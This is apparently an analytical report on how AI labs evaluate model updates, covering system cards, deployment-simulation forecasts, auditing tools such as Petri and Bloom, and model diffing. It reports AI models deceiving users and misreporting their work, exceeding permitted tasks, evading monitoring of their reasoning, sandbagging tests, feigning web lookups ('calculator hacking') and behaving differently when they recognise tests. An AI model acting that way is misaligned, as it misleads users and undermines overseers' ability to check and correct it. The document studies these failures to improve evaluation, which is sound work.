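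Outside testers do not always agree with the lab or with one another, so the results can depend on which testers a lab hires. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the test results in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI's own tests of practical biology showed a slight decline since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. In cybersecurity, UK AISI placed the model at the frontier, but the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and performed below its ability. A simpler explanation is that the groups tested different skills.

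The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic reported about three releases. The entries for GPT-6.2 Astra come from its system card, as thezvi quotes it, and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Release | Compared with | Reported as better | Reported as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Factual accuracy, health answers | Self-harm in simulated conversations |
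| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophancy, hallucination, resistance to misuse, risky actions on its own initiative | Overly discouraging answers; easier to mislead with harmful system prompts or by writing the start of its answer |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Professional work, coding, computer use | More likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work; better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests |

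All three cards report regressions, to the labs' credit. But each lab chose its own tests, so a reader cannot use the table to compare the models. The table does not show, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5 handles conversations about self-harm better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that GPT-6.2 Astra has no problem with flattery.

Some labs publish much less than others. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro, where Google often mentioned a test without giving the result. Thezvi wrote that Anthropic also withheld some results, but less often.

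A long card doesn't guarantee careful testing either. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers topics including users' wellbeing, honesty, reward hacking, sabotage and dangerous capabilities. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* criticizes Anthropic for not taking enough time over the tests. The post also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluating. Because time was short, Anthropic had even used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. If a model shares a blind spot with the model that grades it, the test will miss the problem however many prompts it contains.

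Critics have also questioned what the results can support. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that OpenAI used only three evaluations to compare how often GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being tested. Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that a lab cannot establish broad claims about a model's alignment by counting problems in simulations of ordinary work. Those counts are useful for predicting how the model will do that kind of work, but they are much weaker evidence about situations in which it has more power or a stronger reason to misbehave.

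### When can a version inherit its predecessor's results?

Repeating every test for every update would be expensive, so labs reuse some earlier results. How much they must retest depends partly on their safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each links a lab's precautions to the dangerous things its models can do.

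OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better models. It has two levels of concern, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. To help decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", the warning levels in the first table. The threshold for the virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of their colleagues.

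The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol passed three of the four thresholds for High in biology, so OpenAI gave it the same rating and safeguards as the July version. OpenAI took three shortcuts to reach that decision, and some are more convincing than others.

OpenAI skipped one of the three biology tests for the Critical level. The model had already scored below the threshold on the other two, and OpenAI decides by majority, so the third result could not have changed the rating. That reasoning is sound as long as the majority rule is a good one.

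OpenAI also did not test for self-improvement. The July version had been below High, and the August version scored similarly on several tests of general intelligence. The company had to assume that models with similar general scores are similarly capable of self-improvement. That is likely after a modest update, but testing would have shown whether it was true.

Finally, OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests on a nearly finished version of the model. It said the later training included nothing new "designed to advance cyber capabilities". Training can have effects that nobody designed, as with the goblins, but a last round of tuning is unlikely to teach a model how to break into well-protected systems. Testing before that round is therefore safer for a capability than for a habit such as flattery.

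Other releases have relied more loosely on earlier work. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 Pro uses more computing power on each question than GPT-5.5 does. According to a quotation from OpenAI in 4o4-ai's *GPT-5.5 system card*, the company tested Pro separately only "in certain cases", when the extra power could materially affect the risks or the safeguards.

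Anthropic sometimes carries over a conclusion from earlier models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes the overall alignment risk as very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, the same assessment Anthropic gave in its reports on two earlier models. Such a conclusion is better supported when a lab has run new tests than when it has skipped them because it expected the same result.

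Relying on an earlier version's test results becomes riskier over several updates. Suppose a lab skips a test whenever a new version is no more than 5% more capable than the last one, and each of ten updates adds 4%. No single update triggers the test, but the tenth version is 48% more capable than the one the lab last tested. The lab can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested.

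Signs of a large jump in capability can lead to more testing. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided to expand its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

None of OpenAI's three areas covers how a model talks to people. An update that made a model much more flattering but no more capable would not change any of its ratings. Any test for flattery would have to come from the ordinary release process, which failed in April 2025.

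Labs have released some models without a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, ten days before the flattering GPT-4o update, and claimed that it beat some of the company's other models, particularly at programming. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", a term that OpenAI interprets for itself. OpenAI may still have tested the model's safety, but developers who switched to it had no report to check.

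### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was supposed to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with little help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user first.

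Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that gave two reasons for the decision. The model had not met the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what kind of work it had done.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways, showing less "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. The improvement and the faults may be related. If a lab rewards a model for finishing hard tasks, the model may learn to push past restrictions as well as technical difficulties. Jain spoke of a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment, but OpenAI has not said that rewarding persistence caused the faults. A lab could investigate this by checking whether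 the reward for persistence gave higher scores to answers in which the model had exceeded its permissions, much as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward.

The decision suggests that OpenAI's review had changed since 2025, when the company measured deception mainly to track its progress. In 2026, deception helped stop a flagship release. OpenAI had also moved some testing earlier. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. A model that can operate a computer may do harm inside the company before its release, so a check just before the public release would come too late.

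One cancelled release is weak evidence of how strict the review usually is. Jain's published remarks include neither GPT-6.1 Astra's scores nor the score it would have needed. The decision also came at a time of unusual pressure, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and gained access to government websites. The same test results might not have stopped a release a year earlier. Labs do not normally announce the candidates they reject, so outsiders cannot work out what share of candidates fail the review.

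Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) argues that OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but that a private company should not be the one making it. The next day's release notes illustrate his concern. In them, OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which shares a version number with the shelved model. The company may have had good evidence that Sol did not have the same faults, but it was again the only judge of whether to release the model.

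Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for use in later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. One of Jain's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had been the way the model described its work to users. OpenAI may have judged that the newer model's fault was much milder, but nobody outside the company can check this without scores for the shelved model.

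## Can a lab predict how a new version will behave in use?

Most of the safety tests in a system card use difficult prompts, so their error rates do not show how often a new version will misbehave in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has tried to forecast that rate with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to users' messages from real past conversations. The forecasts were usually right about which kinds of misbehaviour would become much more or less common, but some of the predicted rates were far too low.

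### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. For example, someone planning a trip with GPT-5.2 might ask it in a fourth message to compare two hotels. The researchers would keep the four messages and GPT-5.2's first three answers, delete the rest, and have GPT-5.4 answer the fourth message.

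An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they write instructions for a grading model and leave them unchanged from then on. The share of simulated answers that the grader flags is the forecast. The lab can use it to help decide whether to release the model, and can publish it in the system card. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

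If the lab could rewrite the grading instructions after release, it could make a poor forecast look good, because different graders give very different rates of misbehaviour for the same answers. A grader fixed before release may still misclassify answers, so the lab is forecasting how often that grader will flag misbehaviour, which may differ from how often it occurs.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes to people, such as hateful content or encouragement to depend on it emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

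The researchers simulated only one answer per conversation, so the method does not show how a user would react to the new model or where the conversation would go next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

To decide whether to release a model, a lab first needs to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulations with OpenAI's usual test for its system cards, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. That test covers only nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, the real rates in these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%), about as good as guessing. Across all 20 categories,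 the simulations correctly predicted the direction of changes of that size 84% of the time.

Three of the six wrong predictions for the difficult prompts were about extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed the same while the real failure rate rose, fell and rose again. A lab cannot use a test to tell which version is better if every version passes it.

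The gap is narrower if small changes are counted too. Over all 27 comparisons in the nine categories, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. For sexual content, the simulations were wrong about all three versions. They predicted a rise with GPT-5.1, when the rate fell, and falls with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when it rose.

Williams and colleagues also made most of these predictions after the fact, by simulating earlier releases, though they made their GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the results.

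### How close were the predicted rates?

OpenAI's post about the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were more than ten times as big. The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000.

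| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
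| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful. OpenAI could have learnt before release that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The forecast for emotional reliance would have misled it, because the simulated rate was slightly below GPT-5.2's but the real rate was two and a half times higher.

A forecast is only worth making if it beats a simpler guess, and the simplest guess is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulations would beat that guess. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of flagged answers they later counted, and averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulations scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this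 favourable to the simulations about two thirds of the time.

A few common behaviours largely determined the result because the scoring rule gives them more weight. The simulations' forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for untrue facts and by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, yet the error on untrue facts lowered their score more. When Williams and colleagues counted categories instead, the simulations came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that had changed less. The method seems to add a fairly constant error, which matters less when the real change is large. A lab that expects a modest update to leave most rates alone would often do as well by using the old rates as its forecast.

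Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After its release, they improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting these made the simulations look worse by comparison. In the final analysis, the simulations beat the difficult prompts on the nine shared categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers caution that this is not confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI could have used to decide on the release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

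### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had looked something up. Someone who asks for 17% of 2,340 might get the right answer, 397.8, but think the model had checked it against a source. Training could produce this habit if it rewarded the model for any use of the browser. A test that only checks whether answers are correct would not detect it, and would not have detected OpenAI's goblins either.

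Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and detected the behaviour. OpenAI wrote in one passage of its post that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but the paper describes a test that the researchers ran after the release. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

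For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. In a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, which is also too low, but only by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

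### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because it copies ChatGPT imperfectly, or because people ask the new model different things from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues first ran GPT-5.4 in the copy on real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. A perfect copy would produce the same rates as real use, so any gap must come from the copy. They then ran GPT-5.4 in the same copy on people's conversations with GPT-5.2. Any further difference must come from the conversations.

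Flaws in the copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. The difference may help explain the error on calculator hacking, since behavior that depends on a browser is easily changed if the simulated browser works differently.

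This is good news for OpenAI, because a lab can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026, when GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations, the simulated and real rates of disallowed content typically differed by a factor of only 1.2. That figure doesn't show whether forecasts for behaviour involving tools have improved as much.

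The researchers also found that rates of misbehaviour varied widely from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical category, these swings were larger than the change from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt may have caused some of them. If a lab compares the last month of the old version with the first month of the new one, it may therefore attribute a difference in misbehaviour to the update when it came from a change in what people were asking. Giving both versions the same conversations avoids this.

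### Simulating work with tools

A model's behavior is easier to predict in chat than in coding tasks. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other computers, and each result depends on the state of something outside the conversation. The lab cannot recreate all of these conditions exactly. It also cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the lab is trying to predict.

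Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked it which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

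OpenAI has since applied the idea to a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also reports there that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it acts. If the graders relied on that text, the number of flags may have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

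### Failures that a simulation will probably miss

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Yet a chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day would produce an average of one such failure a day, which would be far too many if each were catastrophic. OpenAI puts the practical detection limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

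Even if a failure appears once in a sample, an audit may miss it. When Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, but did not assume that it would detect one that appeared only once. In principle, a lab could choose conversations in which the failure is more likely and then correct for the biased choice, as in methods for estimating rare events, but it would need some idea of which conversations those are.

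Past conversations also leave out the new tasks that people give a more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some employees use a model trained for very long tasks, then paused access after finding failures that its tests before deployment had not captured.

### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of simulations based on real conversations is that, unlike ordinary tests, they don't look like tests. Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) examines the problem of models recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues measured this problem in GPT-5.2 in three ways. Following Needham's paper, they showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's reasoning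 for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee its work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the model classified as tests when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
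| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. On the other two measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

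The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it answered, or that its behaviour changed as a result. The other rows come closer to showing this, but they count only awareness that the model put into words.

If awareness of being tested does change behaviour, an ordinary test score can be badly misleading. For example, a hypothetical model might deceive users in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, it will deceive in about 1.1% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will deceive in about 9.6% of real tasks, nearly nine times the test rate reported in the system card.

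Comparisons between versions can be even more misleading. Suppose the previous version had the same two rates but recognised only half of the tests. It would have scored 5.5%, and the lab could announce that deception had fallen by 80% when the model had only become better at recognising tests. A lower score supports a claim of better behaviour only if the lab also shows that the new version is no better at recognising the test.

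Apollo Research, an outside reviewer, had early access to GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Tests of ability are less affected, because a model cannot solve a hard maths problem just by noticing that it is being tested. It could still hide an ability by deliberately doing badly.

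### Having one model probe another

A simulation replays what people have already asked. Labs also want to know what a new version would do in situations that are rare or have not come up yet, but writing test scenarios by hand is slow, so Anthropic has developed two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, that use language models to automate most of this work.

In Petri, a tester writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. If one approach is unproductive, the auditor can rewind and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and other traits. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026),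 Anthropic released version 3.0 in May 2026 and handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

For the second version, Anthropic tried to make the conversations look less like tests. It rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the two changes together cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. But to look more realistic, the auditor also introduced opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and less conspicuously, and some models seem to have missed them. When that happens, a lower rate of misbehaviour may only mean that the model didn't notice the opportunities.

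Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs the model inside the software it would use after release, with its real system prompt and tools. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the share of its conversations that passed for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic audits had measured cheating fairly accurately.

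Petri is better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. Anthropic ran each model on 181 seeds with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. A trait's average score depends on how many seeds give the model a chance to show it, and Anthropic describes that number as largely arbitrary. A lab can therefore use Petri to compare an old and a new version on the same seeds, but not to predict how many users will encounter a problem.

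Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and a model works out what would count as an example. It then generates scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, each with its own user and system prompt. Another model acts out the scenarios with the model under test, and a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

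Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) tested their method on ten models that they had given unusual habits through system prompts. Using 50 conversations per model, Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the prompts. The tenth habit was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

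Bloom's main weakness is that its results depend on which model acts out the scenarios. One of the planted habits was to become peppier as the conversation went on. The model with this habit scored about six points higher than the ordinary one when Claude Opus 4.1 asked the questions, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 asked them. A lab that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was hardly there. Bloom also can only measure a behaviour that somebody has described, so it would not have helped with calculator hacking until an audit or an observant user had found it.

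### Searching for differences between versions

A lab that is updating a model can give the old and new versions the same prompts and look for any systematic difference, without choosing in advance which behaviors to check. Researchers call this model diffing.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the answers of two model versions to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group in one claim, such as that one version uses more tables. A judge then checked the claims on 500 prompts that had not been used to produce them.

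The researchers tried the method on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. The stable version was more conversational and less structured than the preview. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, and mathematical notation appeared in 11.1% and 5.2%, respectively. The method needs only the models' answers, so anyone with access to both versions could have found these changes.

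The search worked less well on a harder case. Kempf and colleagues used a small Gemma model that some of the same researchers had trained, for an earlier paper, to assume without saying so that the user is a woman. The search missed this assumption and instead found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought out the assumption, and even those seldom did. A question about how to boil an egg, for example, gets much the same answer whether or not the model assumes the user is a woman. With only 1,000 prompts, the search would also tend to miss rare habits such as the goblins.

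Labs can look for such hidden differences inside the models. One tool, the crosscoder, is similar to the sparse autoencoder that OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona", but it analyses the internal activity of two models together. It separates the features they share from those that only one has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends it for finding "unknown unknowns" in new models, but cautions that it is fallible and that researchers must check its findings in other ways. The method requires the models' weights, so it is of little use to outsiders studying a commercial chatbot.

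### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

People outside OpenAI cannot replay its users' private conversations. To see how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

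With these old conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but it would be a poor basis for disputing a lab's claim that a rate had fallen by 20%.

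Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat only against ChatGPT, the source of its conversations. WildChat may work less well for other companies' chatbots, and there is no reason to expect it to work for coding agents, which hardly existed when people wrote those messages.

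### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has begun to publish simulated rates of disallowed content before it knows the real rates. The system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 included such estimates, which OpenAI later described as experimental. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 goes further and forecasts how the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, would differ from GPT-5.5. OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content on average, but predicted that unacceptable sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

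OpenAI judged only these two changes statistically significant, and it used a lenient test. At its chosen threshold, up to one comparison in ten would look significant by chance if nothing had changed, and OpenAI did not correct for comparing several categories. The earlier simulations had also predicted the wrong direction for sexual content all three times. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its software, so the new forecast may well be better, but readers can't tell without seeing the real rate.

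The same card could have reported how accurate the forecasts for GPT-5.5 were, since people had by then been using that model for some time. OpenAI wrote that it could not check them fairly because it had changed its simulation too much to compare the old estimates with the new measurements. It promised to make such checks a priority in future cards. To do so, it will have to leave each forecast's graders unchanged until the results are in, or run the old and new graders side by side.

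## How do labs justify what they announce?

An announcement of a tuned version often makes several claims, and a lab may have strong evidence for one and none for another. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, it announced that answers would be shorter and less flattering. The same day, it published test results in which the new version made more factual errors than the version it replaced.

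### What OpenAI told users about GPT-6 Luna

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the full release note, which is four sentences long. In the first, OpenAI promises more concise answers and less "overly flattering language". The other three list who gets the update: people on the Free and Go plans, people who use ChatGPT without signing in, and Plus and Pro subscribers who have used up their messages with the main model. OpenAI gives no figures in the note and mentions no regressions.

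OpenAI put the figures in an addendum to Luna's system card. Infobae reports that the 29 October version had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart but gave the health scores in tables.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
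| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 | −12% |

A small change near the top of a scale can matter more than it seems. On HealthBench Consensus, the points Luna missed rose from 5.0 to 6.7, an increase of a third.

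Few users who read the note would have found the addendum. OpenAI called the model "GPT-6" in the note and "GPT-6 Luna" in the title of the addendum. To connect the two, a user had to know that free accounts run Luna, which OpenAI had explained in ChatGPT's release notes on 7 October. At the end of October, those release notes had no entry for the update. The only item under 29 October was about usage allowances on paid plans.

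The evidence for shorter answers is reasonably good. A 12% cut in average length on health questions is easy to measure, although answers about recipes or homework may have shrunk by more or less. OpenAI's note gives no evidence of less flattery. The AI site Mixed, cited by Infobae, pointed out that the note has no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery.

OpenAI could have supported that claim with a fairly small test. Suppose a fixed grader finds flattery in 8% of the old version's answers and 6% of the new one's (invented rates). With about 2,500 answers from each version, the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It would still have to define flattery. Outsiders may now have less published guidance on what counts as flattery, because on the day of the Luna update OpenAI also revised its Model Spec and, according to Releasebot, removed most of the detailed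 guidance on style.

### Did the answers get worse, or only shorter?

A fall in a test score may be due to chance. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's MentalHealthBench score, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary if OpenAI repeated the test with similar questions. If the old version's score has the same standard error and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97² + 0.97²), or 1.37 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 3.05-point fall, from about 0.4 to 5.7 points.

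So the fall is probably real, but it could be slight or nearly twice as large as the reported figure. The interval may be too wide. If OpenAI gave both versions the same questions, some would have been hard for both, and the two errors would partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the interval narrows to 1.1 to 5.0 points. OpenAI could calculate the interval exactly from the scores on each question.

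Shorter answers should not explain the lower HealthBench score, because OpenAI adjusts the score for length. The adjustment penalises answers longer than 2,000 characters, and Luna's answers moved closer to that limit. If the adjustment worked as usual, the new version had a smaller penalty and still scored 2.2 points lower, so its score before the adjustment must have fallen by more than that.

The factual errors are also hard to attribute to shorter answers. Cutting text from an answer cannot add a mistake, so the share of answers with at least one error should fall or stay the same. The share of statements that are false can rise, though. If one of an answer's 20 statements is false, the rate is 5%, and removing three true statements raises it to 5.9% without adding an error. OpenAI has used the share of answers with an error in earlier announcements. If that is one of the six measures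 here, brevity alone does not explain the result.

The fact that all six measures got worse also shows little unless we know by how much. If the update made no difference and the measures were independent, all six would get worse by chance 1 time in 64. But if they came from three sets of prompts, with two measures each that moved together, the chance would be 1 in 8. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for the 7 October version, includes a test on cases that users had flagged. Such tests tend to favour newer models, so if one of the six measures comes from a test like this, a worse score for the newer version is stronger evidence than usual of a real decline.

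OpenAI could have checked whether shorter answers had to be less accurate. It could have used the system prompt to tell the 7 October version to write answers about 12% shorter, then run the same tests. If accuracy didn't fall, that would suggest the new training had caused the loss of accuracy, and editing the prompt would have been a better way to shorten the answers.

### Better than which version?

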